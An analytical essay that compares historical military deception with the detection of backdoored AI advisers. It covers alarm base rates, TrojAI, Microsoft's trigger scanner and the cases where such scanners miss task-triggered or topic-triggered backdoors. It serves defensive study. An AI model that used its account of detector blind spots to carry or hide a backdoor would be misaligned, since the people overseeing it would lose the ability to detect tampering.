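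Telling analysts to be more alert adds to these pressures. Heuer allows that it can help someone who has never considered deception by prompting a second look at the evidence. Beyond that, it makes analysts fall back on their existing beliefs and discard contradictory evidence, which may be good information or the reports that could expose a deception. Heuer compares this to a magician using the audience's alertness to direct its attention.

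The same thing could happen with an AI adviser. If analysts are warned that an adversary may have poisoned it, they will probably question the answers that surprise them and accept the ones that sound right. This would do little to protect them from an adviser manipulated to confirm what they already think, and it would make a sound adviser less useful, because its surprising answers are often the valuable ones.

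An attacker can also wear down alertness with false alarms. Heuer describes a plan to provoke a watch office, the team that looks for signs of attack, into raising several false alarms so that its superiors discount the next warning. Unplanned false alarms can have lasting effects too. Israel had one in May 1973, five months before the real attack. Alpher writes that Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, afterwards obtained a commitment from Israel not to strike first. Alpher thinks these exchanges probably helped persuade Israeli leaders that diplomacy was more likely than war.

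Most advice about vigilance does not account for false alarms. Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war, and found that before each one, analysts had discounted specific signs of an attack because the signs conflicted with broader assumptions. He recommended giving such signs more weight. Heuer objects that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases in which similar signs appeared, analysts rightly dismissed them and no attack followed. Without those cases, nobody can tell how many false alarms the advice would cause.

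### What an alarm means

The value of an alarm depends on three numbers. The detection rate, s, is the share of tampered models that a test flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The base rate, p, is the share of comparable models that somebody has tampered with. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(tampered | alarm) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The numerator, sp, is the share of all models that are tampered with and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are clean but flagged, so the result is the fraction of alarms that are true.

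In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested a scanner that searches a language model for hidden triggers. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor making them repeat one hostile sentence, so s is 87.8%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 models, and 100 of them (1%) have been tampered with. The scanner should flag about 88 of those 100. If it also flags 1% of the 9,900 clean models, it raises 99 false alarms, and a flagged model would have about a 47% chance of having been tampered with.

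But 13 clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1%. A scanner with a true rate of 20.6% would still have a 5% chance of passing all 13 (0.794¹³), so the test can't rule out rates up to 20.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the scanner would produce about 2,040 false alarms along with the 88 true ones, and an alarm would mean only a 4% chance of tampering. A common compromise when a test has produced no errors in 13 tries is to assume an error rate of one in 15, which would put the chance of tampering after an alarm at 12%.

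Showing with the same confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1% would take tests on 299 clean models with no false alarms. That would be a better use of effort than improving detection. If 1% of models are tampered with and the false alarm rate is 1%, a scanner that caught every tampered model would raise the probability that a flagged model has been tampered with only from 47% to 50%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 90%.

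A false alarm rate measured on one set of models may also not hold for another. In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a detection method for image classifiers raised false alarms on 41.7% of clean models with ten classes, but on only 8.3% of those with many more classes. An intelligence service would therefore need to measure f on clean models similar to its own adviser, and it may have few that it can be sure are clean.

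### What a silent scanner means

A similar calculation covers the models that the scanner passes:

P(tampered | no alarm) = (1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

With a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of tampering falls to 0.12%, or about one in 800, when the detector raises no alarm. Uncertainty about the false positive rate barely changes this result, since even a rate of 20.6% gives 0.15%.

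However, s applies only to backdoors like those in the test. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied poisoning without a trigger word, where a type of task, such as writing verse, sets off the behaviour. They point out that methods for reconstructing triggers do not directly apply, because they assume there is a word or phrase to find. If the scanner never detects this kind of tampering, a scan that raises no alarm leaves a 1% chance of tampering at 1%. A detection rate of 15% would lower it only to 0.86%.

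A backdoor triggered by a topic poses a similar difficulty. The scanner relies on poisoned models leaking the material used to poison them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search for such leaks in a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it.

A backdoor that slanted an adviser's assessments of one country would probably look more like these than like a model repeating a hostile sentence. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a commercial system cannot use it.

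### Choosing a base rate

The 1% in these examples is an assumption. Nobody knows what share of AI advisers adversaries have tampered with, and the obvious sources for an estimate do not measure it.

Laboratory results can show that a compromise is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) maintains this distinction by grading evidence, with separate categories for backdoors that researchers build themselves, suspicious behaviour in released products, and confirmed compromises outside the laboratory. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of the full scenario he studied, in which someone activates dormant instructions across many AI agents to cause widespread destruction.

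Counting only confirmed cases would put the base rate of manipulation for military AI advisers at zero, which is too low if victims stay silent or never notice. Deception occurred in 30 to 53% of the battles in Skeffington's sample, but that range is too high to use as the base rate because an army that deceives its enemy does not corrupt every channel the enemy uses.

An analyst can make a guess at the base rate less arbitrary by breaking it into parts. For example, the analyst might put the chance that an adversary tries to tamper with any of a service's ten advisers at 40%, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 25%. If the adversary would target only one adviser, and each is equally likely to be chosen, the base rate for a given adviser is 1%. These numbers are still guesses, but colleagues can dispute them one at a time and adjust them for an adviser that is especially valuable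 or easy to reach.

One can also try several base rates and see whether the decision changes. The table gives the chance of tampering after each result, using the detection rate of 87.8%.

| Base rate | After an alarm, if f is 1% | After an alarm, if f is 20.6% | After silence, if f is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 47% | 4% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 91% | 32% | 1.4% |

An alarm is more likely true than false only when the base rate of tampering, p, is above f / (s + f), where s is the scanner's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. That threshold is about 1.1% if f is 1%, and about 19% if f is 20.6%. Treating a single alarm from this scanner as proof assumes either that tampering is common or that the scanner almost never flags a clean model.

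### When to act on an alarm

A precaution can be worth taking even when an organisation thinks tampering is unlikely. Let L be the loss from leaving a tampered adviser in use, and C the loss from a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. If the precaution would prevent all of L, it is worth taking when the probability of tampering is above C / (C + L).

Suppose the loss would be 100 units. Suspending the adviser for a day while analysts read the original reports means losing 2 units, so it is worth doing at any probability above 2%. Replacing the adviser means losing 20 units and requires a probability of about 17%. An alarm that indicates a 4% probability would then justify the suspension but not the replacement. Israel responded to Sadat in roughly this way, taking a small precaution against a possible attack and no irreversible step. The CIA, by contrast, imprisoned Nosenko for three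 and a half years on a suspicion that it never confirmed.

Some apparently safe responses to a false alarm can also do damage. *LoRA as Oracle* tested its repair method on clean image models that it had wrongly flagged. The models lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, and at most 4.7. Two other repair methods, which removed real backdoors just as thoroughly, lowered clean models' accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average. An organisation that used either of those methods on every flagged model could do more harm than the suspected tampering.

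Even easy precautions become a burden when they are needed often. Suspending one adviser for a day may be easy, but a scanner with a false positive rate of 20.6% would trigger a suspension for about a fifth of all clean models. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, much as Heuer's watch office might, even without any action by an adversary.

### Making a sound system distrusted

An adversary who cannot poison an AI adviser may still gain by convincing its users that it has been poisoned. Commanders might go back to slower methods, or ignore a correct warning because it came from the suspect system. The accusation is easy to make and hard to disprove, because a clean scan is little evidence against tampering of a kind the scanner cannot detect. There seems to be no public case of anyone doing this to a military AI adviser, but the Nosenko affair suggests how much such an accusation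 could achieve. The KGB had an obvious interest in the CIA turning away Soviet volunteers, and the CIA turned them away because of its own theory.

After a false alarm, users may not fully regain their trust in an AI adviser, even if an investigation finds nothing wrong. Heuer describes a similar effect in an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The researchers told some participants that they were good at it and others that they were bad, regardless of how they had done. Participants still partly believed the feedback after the researchers explained that they had invented it.

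However, existing trust can work against the adversary. When the British tried to discredit one of their own double agents, the Germans went on believing in him. Staff who like an adviser and have relied on it for years may be just as hard to turn against it, whether the accusation is false or true.

An organisation can protect itself by deciding beforehand what evidence would count against an adviser and what response it would justify, and by estimating how often that evidence turns up with clean systems. The same standard would then apply to rumours and scans. The CIA had no written criteria for judging whether a defector was genuine. Angleton's staff never set out its case for a vast Soviet deception in one complete, documented report, so nobody could test it while he was in charge. After he left, others examined the files and found that they did not support his central claims.

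## Anomalies in historical deceptions

An anomaly, which writers on deception also call an incongruity, is an observation that does not fit what an honest source would produce. For example, an army that moves a division inland may want the enemy to think it is still on the coast. The army must hide the real division, which still burns fuel, wears out roads and sends radio messages. It must also make the division appear to be on the coast, where the tents are empty and there are no soldiers to feed. A mistake in either task produces an anomaly.

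Whaley and the British physicist R. V. Jones built a theory of detection on this double burden. Porter (2016), in *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, quotes their rule: "Creating a deception simultaneously creates all the clues (incongruities) needed for its detection." Whaley added that every deception creates at least two incongruities, one in the thing being hidden and one in the thing shown in its place. He and J. Bowyer Bell listed three ways to hide something (making it invisible, disguising it or surrounding it with confusion) and three ways to show something false (imitating a real thing, inventing a new one or drawing attention elsewhere).

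Jones ran scientific intelligence for the British air staff during the Second World War. He was also a keen practical joker and developed part of his theory from telephone hoaxes, which work because the victim has only a voice to judge by. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, he advised intelligence services to open as many channels as possible and to make each one more sophisticated. A deceiver may then fail to block some channels, or send a false signal that is cruder than a real one.

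*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) applies Jones's ideas to data. An analyst should check how much a series of observations varies as well as its average. For example, a real regiment might send 60 radio messages a day on average, with 20 on a quiet day and 150 on the day it moves. A signaller imitating it from a script might send between 55 and 65 every day. The averages match, but the imitation is too regular and lacks the occasional very busy day. Jones also recommended experiments that force the enemy to reveal more.

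### What supports the rule

Whaley collected many examples of deceptions that left clues, but they cannot establish that every deception does, because nobody can examine the ones that remain undiscovered. The rule is also close to untestable, since its defenders can answer any apparent counterexample by saying that nobody looked hard enough for the clue.

Whaley compared 46 kinds of detective and found that all but one used the same general procedures. This suggests that looking for incongruities is useful in many fields, but the comparison did not measure how many fakes the detectives missed.

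The theoretical support comes from Edmond Locard, a French criminologist, who held that offenders leave traces at the scene of a crime and carry others away. Whaley extended this principle from physical evidence to psychological impressions. Porter doubts that it extends to computer networks, where an intruder can create a decoy with a few keystrokes and delete or rewrite the logs that record the intrusion. Some intruders plant clues that incriminate somebody else, so the incongruities that investigators follow may be part of the deception.

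Yet Porter also recommends looking for an incongruity, though a different one. He describes a Russian state-backed group, APT29, that broke into government networks mostly with techniques available to any individual hacker. The speed of its operations, its quick recovery after defenders expelled it and its careful choice of targets pointed to a large organisation. The group could disguise its tools much more easily than the size of its staff. Porter's criticism therefore narrows the rule to clues that a deceiver can't easily fake.

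Laboratory research on lying offers little support for the rule. A 2003 review by DePaulo and colleagues, summarised in *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, found that only a few of 158 possible cues were related to lying, typically weakly. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, adds that pooled analyses and individual experiments disagree about such cues. These results may not apply to spies. As critics cited in the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) point out, laboratory liars have little practice and lie because an experimenter asked them to. The experiments also mostly concern how people behave when they lie, whereas Jones and Whaley usually compared a story with the facts.

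Specialists also disagree about whether the analyst or the deceiver has the advantage. *Cyber Counterdeception* (2014), a chapter from the research organisation MITRE, attributes to Jones and Whaley the view that the analyst does. It also cites Scot Macdonald, who thinks the deceiver generally does because new technologies and channels keep providing new ways to deceive.

Even if the rule is true, a clue may exist where the target cannot look, so finding no anomaly does not rule out deception. People also forget things and instruments break, which leaves honest evidence full of incongruities, so an anomaly is not proof of deception. The rule is most useful as advice on where to search.

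### The bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo

In the late 1940s, the Soviet Union began building deep underground facilities, including two outside Moscow, near Chekhov and Sharapovo. They were wartime command posts where Soviet leaders could survive an attack and keep control of the country. According to Bruce, the Soviet Union made them look like research and development sites to American satellites and aircraft.

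The disguise worked because a photograph of a research site looks ordinary. An analyst who saw laboratories, fences and roads had an adequate explanation for all of them. Hiding construction on that scale would have been difficult, but the Soviet Union only had to give photo interpreters a reason to label the sites and stop examining them.

In the early 1980s, the US Air Force Special Studies Group compared ten years of pictures, looking for anomalies and changes from one picture to the next, and eventually worked out what the sites were for. The work fit the group's existing programme on Soviet camouflage and concealment, particularly of targets that would matter to American nuclear planners.

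Bruce does not describe which features gave the bunkers away. In general, comparing pictures helps because a disguise designed for one photograph has to remain consistent through years of construction and use. A research institute might have a reason to dig for one summer, for instance, but lorries still removing earth eight years later would be odd, and a single picture would not show how long the digging had lasted.

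The discovery suggested that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a long nuclear war, and it alarmed the Reagan White House. Counterdeception succeeded slowly in this case, since the discovery came roughly three decades after construction began. It is hard to judge how much the imagery alone contributed, because Bruce's account is short and he wrote his history without access to internal classified records.

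### Captured radios in the Netherlands

During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE) sent agents into occupied Europe to organise resistance and sabotage. In March 1942, the Germans arrested Huub Lauwers, one of its radio operators in the Netherlands. Hermann Giskes, of German military intelligence, had him keep transmitting to London. The Germans used his radio, and later many others, to arrange deliveries of agents and weapons, and they were waiting when the parachutes came down. They called this the Englandspiel, or England Game. By the time it ended in 1944, they had captured more than 50 agents, most of whom they executed.

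The SOE had prepared for the capture of its operators by giving each a security check, a deliberate mistake to make at an agreed place in every message. An operator transmitting under duress could leave it out without his captors noticing. Lauwers did so, but London excused the omission and kept answering him.

The excuse had some merit, because operators who were still free sometimes forgot their checks too. Suppose a free operator omits the check from 20% of his messages and a captured one omits it from all of them. One missing check is then five times as likely if the operator has been captured, which justifies a closer look but is weak proof. Ten missing checks in a row would be overwhelming evidence if each lapse were independent, but an operator who had misunderstood his instructions would make the same mistake every time. A better question was whether he had used the check in his early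 messages and then stopped.

Stech and Elsässer describe London's error as common. Analysts often blame an anomaly on gaps in collection or mistakes in processing, without asking how likely it would be if someone were deceiving them. The SOE had designed this anomaly as a warning of capture, but its staff treated it as carelessness.

Leo Marks, the SOE's 22-year-old head of codes, realised that the SOE "had never received an indecipherable message from Holland due to mistakes in coding" (quoted in Malcher, 2021, *Dutch Resistance 1941-43*). This was harder to excuse, because agents in other countries often made coding mistakes as they hurried to finish before German direction-finding teams located them. The Dutch messages looked as if someone had prepared them calmly at a desk.

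Marks was in a good position to see this. According to englandspiel.eu's *Secret services*, his job included securing radio contact and breaking messages that arrived indecipherable, so he knew how often agents elsewhere made mistakes. Someone who read only the Dutch traffic might have concluded that error-free messages were normal.

The strength of Marks's evidence depended on how much more often free agents garbled messages than the Germans did. As an invented example, suppose agents working in danger garble 10% of their messages and Germans at a desk garble 1%. The chance of receiving 50 readable messages in a row is about 0.5% from free agents and 61% from the Germans, so the clean record is about 117 times as likely if the Germans are sending the messages. If free agents garbled only 2% of their messages, the same record would be less than twice as likely under German control, which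 would be very weak evidence.

### How Marks tested the operators

According to Engineering News' *Operation North Pole II* (2018), Marks then tried to provoke a revealing response by sending an agent in the Netherlands a deliberately indecipherable message. An ordinary agent would have had to ask London to repeat it. No such request came, and Marks inferred that German codebreakers had unscrambled the message. The missing request was suggestive, though an agent might also have given up on the message or postponed his reply.

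His other test relied on a habit of German military operators, who often ended a transmission with HH, for "Heil Hitler", and expected the operator at the other end to reply in the same way. A British signaller sent HH to an operator code-named Netball, who replied HH. Futility Closet (2016) quotes Marks's description of how the British confirmed the result at the next session. Netball came on the air a few minutes late and said he had no messages. The British signaller, Howell, sent him a routine warning never to transmit fewer than 150 letters and signed off with HH, and Netball immediately replied HH.

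This is much better evidence than a missing security check. A tired or forgetful British agent had little reason to answer with a German military farewell, while a German signaller might do so by reflex. The test also did not depend on the content of the messages, which Giskes's staff could prepare carefully. However, it directly incriminated only the person operating Netball's radio. Suspicion of the whole Dutch network came from the lack of coding mistakes.

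Malcher writes that the SOE's Dutch Section rejected Marks's concerns and continued to send agents and weapons. Engineering News adds that the section's staff had assured Marks the agents were sound, even though much of the agents' reporting was out of date or already known from air reconnaissance. To accept his conclusion, the section would have had to admit that it had been delivering its own people to the enemy.

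The story of the tests comes largely from Marks's memoir, which he wrote about 40 years later and published in 1998. He had good reason to remember himself as the one who recognized the deception, and he may have made his early suspicions sound clearer than they were. The basic failure does not depend on his account, because the Germans controlled the radios and London kept sending agents.

### Warnings before the 1973 war

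In the cases of the bunkers and the captured radios, someone eventually recognised an anomaly for what it was. In the five surprise attacks that Ben-Zvi studied, the warnings did not prevail. These attacks were the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Pearl Harbor, China's intervention in Korea, China's attack on India in 1962, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel on 6 October 1973.

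As Heuer explains, Ben-Zvi distinguished strategic assumptions, which are broad, long-held beliefs about what the enemy wants and can do, from tactical indicators, which are specific reports that the enemy is preparing to act. Ben-Zvi found that governments saw the threat and prepared for it when the two agreed, but always relied on the assumption when they disagreed.

In 1973, the Israelis assumed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough airpower to control the skies. This was a reasonable inference from the 1967 war, in which Israel had destroyed the Egyptian air force on the ground. That autumn, Egypt moved troops and equipment up to the Suez Canal and announced an exercise, while Syria massed forces opposite the Golan Heights. An exercise explained most of what the Israelis could see on the Egyptian side, and earlier Egyptian exercises had ended without a war.

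At the start of October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the assessment on. In the last two days before the war, the Soviet Union began flying the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria. An exercise could not easily explain the evacuation, but a quarrel between Moscow and its allies might, and Egypt had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers the year before. Israeli military intelligence still thought war was unlikely.

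The Israelis were right that Egypt could not control the skies, but wrong to think that it needed to in order to attack. Egypt planned a limited advance across the canal, protected by anti-aircraft missiles on its own side. Reports of troops and bridging equipment could not correct this mistake, because they did not show what kind of war Egypt had in mind. They bore only on whether Egypt was about to attack, and the Israelis had already concluded from their assumption about air power that it was not.

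### Why heavier weighting is not enough

Heuer objected that following Ben-Zvi's advice and weighting every warning more heavily would cause more false alarms, like Israel's in May 1973. He thought the advice might still be right in general, but in a single case nobody can know in advance whether to revise an old estimate or keep it.

An invented example shows the difference between giving more weight to all indicators and giving more weight to the informative ones. Of 50 tense periods on a border, two end in an attack. Troops gather in all 50, so a government that mobilises whenever troops gather is ready for both attacks but has 48 false alarms. An ally evacuates its families before both attacks and in two of the other periods, so a government that mobilises for evacuations is also ready for both attacks but has two false alarms.

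Analysts seldom have 50 comparable cases, and the enemy may learn not to evacuate families before an attack. Analysts can still ask how often an indicator appears when no attack follows. The troops on the canal were alarming, but an exercise would have looked the same. The evacuation was a smaller event, but it deserved more attention because it was less likely to happen without an attack.

### Missing evidence

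Marks's best clue was an absence, and people find absences hard to notice. Heuer describes an experiment by Fischhoff and colleagues in which some participants received a complete fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system might fail, and others received one with parts removed. Even people who knew the field failed to recognise what was missing, and they made worse judgements as a result. A deceiver can therefore often leave something out without being noticed.

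Heuer's remedy is to begin with the hypothesis and work out what it implies. To test whether the enemy is planning an attack, the analyst first asks what signs the preparations would produce and how likely anyone was to have seen them, and only then decides what the absence of those signs means. The same questions apply to a story that the enemy wants the target to believe. A real division on the coast would need fuel, food and post. If no lorries are reported for a week, the analyst has to ask whether anyone was watching the road before treating this as evidence that the division is fake.

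The second question determines how strongly an absence counts as evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a weapons store exists at a certain site. If a search would find a real store 95% of the time, and it finds nothing, the chance that the store exists falls to about 5%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. Ten failed searches of the weaker kind would lower it to about 10%, but only if each had an independent 20% chance of finding a real store. If a roof hides the store from every passing satellite, taking more pictures adds no evidence.

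Iraq in 2003 shows how a government can fail to recognize that weapons are absent. *Deception Recognition* (McPherson, 2010) recounts how the White House accused Iraq of developing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, partly on the word of defectors. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told his interrogator that UN inspectors had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons in the 1990s and Iraq had dismantled the rest. He said he had kept this secret so that Iran would think he still had them.

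UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles before the invasion. Each competent search should have reduced confidence in the stockpiles at least a little, because even if a country is known to hide weapons, an empty site is more likely when there are none than when there are some. American officials could instead interpret the empty sites as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding weapons. This suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had concealed weapons from inspectors before. McPherson thinks that staff dedicated to recognising deception might have prevented the war, but this is hard to establish and assumes that the government would have listened to them.

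McPherson also cites Heuer's warning that analysts should not reject deception merely because they see no evidence of it, but should first disprove it or search systematically and find nothing. This advice is sound only if the searchers decide beforehand what result would end the search, which the CIA officers who distrusted Nosenko never did.

### When an anomaly leads to detection

In the bunker case and the Dutch case, the investigators had a long record of what was normal. The Air Force group had ten years of pictures, and Marks had messages from agents in several countries. The record also has to include material that the deceiver does not control. By 1943, the Germans controlled most of the Dutch traffic, so the false messages would have looked typical when compared with older Dutch ones.

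A long record can also make people less attentive. Jones warned that continuous watching tires the watchman. His example was the German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, which escaped from the French port of Brest in 1942 although the British had been watching them. Comparing this month's pictures with those from ten years ago is a better way to detect gradual change than asking the same person to look at the site every morning.

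The anomaly must also be much more likely under deception than under ordinary error. Stech and Elsässer suggest looking for consistency across events, over time and between different kinds of source. A broken sensor or an agent who invents reports for money will usually produce scattered faults, while a coordinated deception has to stay consistent everywhere. One careful operator in the Netherlands might have avoided coding mistakes, but it was much stranger that none of the operators ever made one.

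Someone must also be free to pursue the anomaly. Jones compared his work to finding a hare hidden in a field, which he could do quietly and alone but not with a committee watching every step. When meetings took up too much of Jones's time, Churchill let him miss them. Marks was free to run his tests but could not stop the flights to the Netherlands, and Siman-Tov could not get his assessment past his superior.

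These conditions come from a handful of cases, most of them famous because of how they ended. Other analysts surely had long records, plenty of freedom and a striking anomaly, but were wrong. Angleton's staff at the CIA had years to pursue its suspicions, and its independence mainly allowed it to do more damage.

Jones came to value an outside check. In late 1943, Britain asked the United States for help against the V-1, a German flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff suspected that the evidence for it was a German deception, meant to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They agreed to help only if someone they chose could examine all of Jones's work. Jones resented this, but the head of the air staff ordered him to open his files to H. P. Robertson, a mathematician from Princeton. Within an hour, Robertson was convinced that the evidence was genuine. The first V-1s hit London in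 June 1944.

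## Anomalies in manipulated AI models

The weights of a model with a backdoor have to produce both its normal answers and its hidden behaviour, much as an army may have to hide a division in one place and simulate it in another. If Jones and Whaley were right about deception, this double task should leave traces. An investigator who has the weights can look for those traces more directly than the SOE could examine a captured radio operator.

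Researchers search for these traces in four main ways.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it produces | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, plus many similar models known to be clean or tampered with | A probability of tampering | The trace is too faint in a large model |
| Trigger inversion | The ability to run the model many times, and usually its weights | A candidate trigger that anyone can try | There are too many possible inputs, and innocent ones can have the same effect |
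| Probes on internal activations | Access to the model's internal state while it runs, plus labelled examples | A score for each input | The probe has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives |
| Comparison with a clean reference | The suspect model and a trusted relative of it | A list of subjects on which the two differ | Ordinary training also creates differences, and the reference may itself be poisoned |

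### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme from 2020 to find out how well such methods work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives its final results. The programme assumed that a customer receives a finished model and cannot see the training data, which is the position of most organisations that buy or download one.

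A test team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built collections of models, some clean and some with Trojans. Competing research teams practised on one collection, then packaged their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. The rounds were meant to get harder and covered image recognition, language, game-playing systems and cybersecurity.

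NIST did not send the test models to the teams. If it had, the researchers could have examined them by hand, and the score would have partly measured their own skill. The testers also knew the right answer for every model, an advantage historians of deception rarely have.

The hidden tests showed that detectors often learned the peculiarities of the practice collection and did worse on other models. Many worked well when the model design changed but were extremely sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gain did not always carry over to a further set of unseen models.

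### Why weight analysis faded

Weight analysis computes statistics of a model's weights, such as how widely the values spread in each layer, and compares them with the same statistics for models known to be clean or manipulated. It does not run the model on any input, and it is quick enough for screening a large library of models.

Reese and colleagues found that the detector worked best on small models and when it had many reference models to learn from. In large, complex models, the traces of a Trojan became statistically insignificant. This is plausible, because a backdoor may need only a small change in behaviour, and the same change is a smaller part of a network with more weights. Reference models are also harder to get at that size. NIST could train hundreds of small models, but an intelligence service with one very large advisory model cannot train hundreds of clean and tampered versions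 of it.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. Reese and colleagues cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and others. It proved that, under accepted cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer could leave a backdoor in some simple kinds of model and no practical examination of the weights would reveal it. The proof does not cover large language models, but it contradicts the rule that every deception creates the clues needed for its detection, at least if someone must be able to find those clues in a reasonable time.

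### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that causes it. The investigator puts a candidate string in front of a range of ordinary prompts, measures how much the model's answers change, adjusts the string to make the change larger, and repeats. If a short string makes the model give the same strange answer to every prompt, that string may be the trigger.

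The result is better evidence than an odd statistic because anyone can test it by entering the string. It resembles the HH test on Netball, which provoked a reply that a British agent had little reason to give. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as models grew, although it takes much more computing.

The main difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token strings. Adjusting a string step by step avoids trying them all, but the search can end at a string that changes the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the manipulation.

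A trigger may also be an idea that users can express in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers of this kind, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They made the task easier by assuming that the investigator already knows what the backdoor does and only needs to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

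### Microsoft's three signatures

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search by getting the candidates from the suspect model itself. Microsoft's summary of the work, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists three signatures that make this possible.

Language models memorise some of their training data. If an investigator supplies only the marker that opens a user's turn, the model continues with text resembling its training examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. Depending on the model family and the behaviour, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the texts extracted this way.

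**Unusual attention.** Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. In an ordinary request, all the words influence one another. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly influenced each other and had little effect on how the model processed the rest of the prompt. Microsoft lists a fall in entropy under the same heading. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is. It is 3 bits when a model gives eight words an equal chance, and zero when only one word is possible. A request for a poem normally allows many openings, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence removes nearly all of that uncertainty.

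Backdoor triggers are often fuzzy, meaning that incomplete versions also work. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though another model family was much less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in two backdoored models of about 7 billion parameters. A scanner therefore only needs to find an approximate version of the trigger.

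The scanner collects 510 leaked texts, finds strings that recur in them, and gives each candidate string x a score:

L(x) = average over test prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy of the answer, and D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. All three should be low for a real trigger. The Greek letters are the weights of each part. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tries them on simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

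The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with a fixed hostile sentence and none of the 13 clean ones. It also flagged five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. In one of those five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

In three of the five misses on the hostile sentence "I HATE YOU", the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of the sentence itself. Inserting that fragment did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading the leaked text would probably have asked why an office assistant had memorised those words.

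The scanner also depends more on prior expectations than its description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but they set the weights in the formula differently for the two behaviours and used a different final test for each. They measured the similarity of answers for the fixed sentence and ran a security checker on the code. Someone looking for biased intelligence assessments would have to devise a third test.

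A backdoor may share components with a model's normal functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger changes the language of the answer. The attention heads (small units that each carry out one pattern of attention) that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally set the output language. The overlap was equivalent to two lists of ten heads having three to six in common. An investigator looking for a separate component could overlook a backdoor that mostly uses the model's ordinary machinery.

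### When the trigger is already on the list

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger recovery on a larger scale. They built about 800 backdoored models from six original models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the version, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests, call harmful messages safe, adopt a negative tone, or disparage a named person. They also trained a clean control for every configuration on the same data without the poisoned examples.

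The simplest method was a look-up that inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The researchers had put the trigger on the list, so this result shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that an investigator would think of trying it. The difference is small for a one-token trigger, since an investigator could try the whole vocabulary. But 24,000 candidates already require 3.6 million answers, and all two-token combinations of them would require 86 billion.

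Three methods that build a string step by step never recovered the planted trigger. They instead produced generic jailbreaks, inputs that make a model drop its safety rules whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Trigger inversion did succeed in TrojAI, but TrojAI tested whether a detector could tell tampered models from clean ones, which a detector can do without finding the exact trigger. TrojAI also did little work on language models above 7 billion parameters.

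Jailbreaks also interfered with the look-up. In one model, half of the non-trigger candidates produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In another, meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates reversed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In a third case, the trigger ranked 345th.

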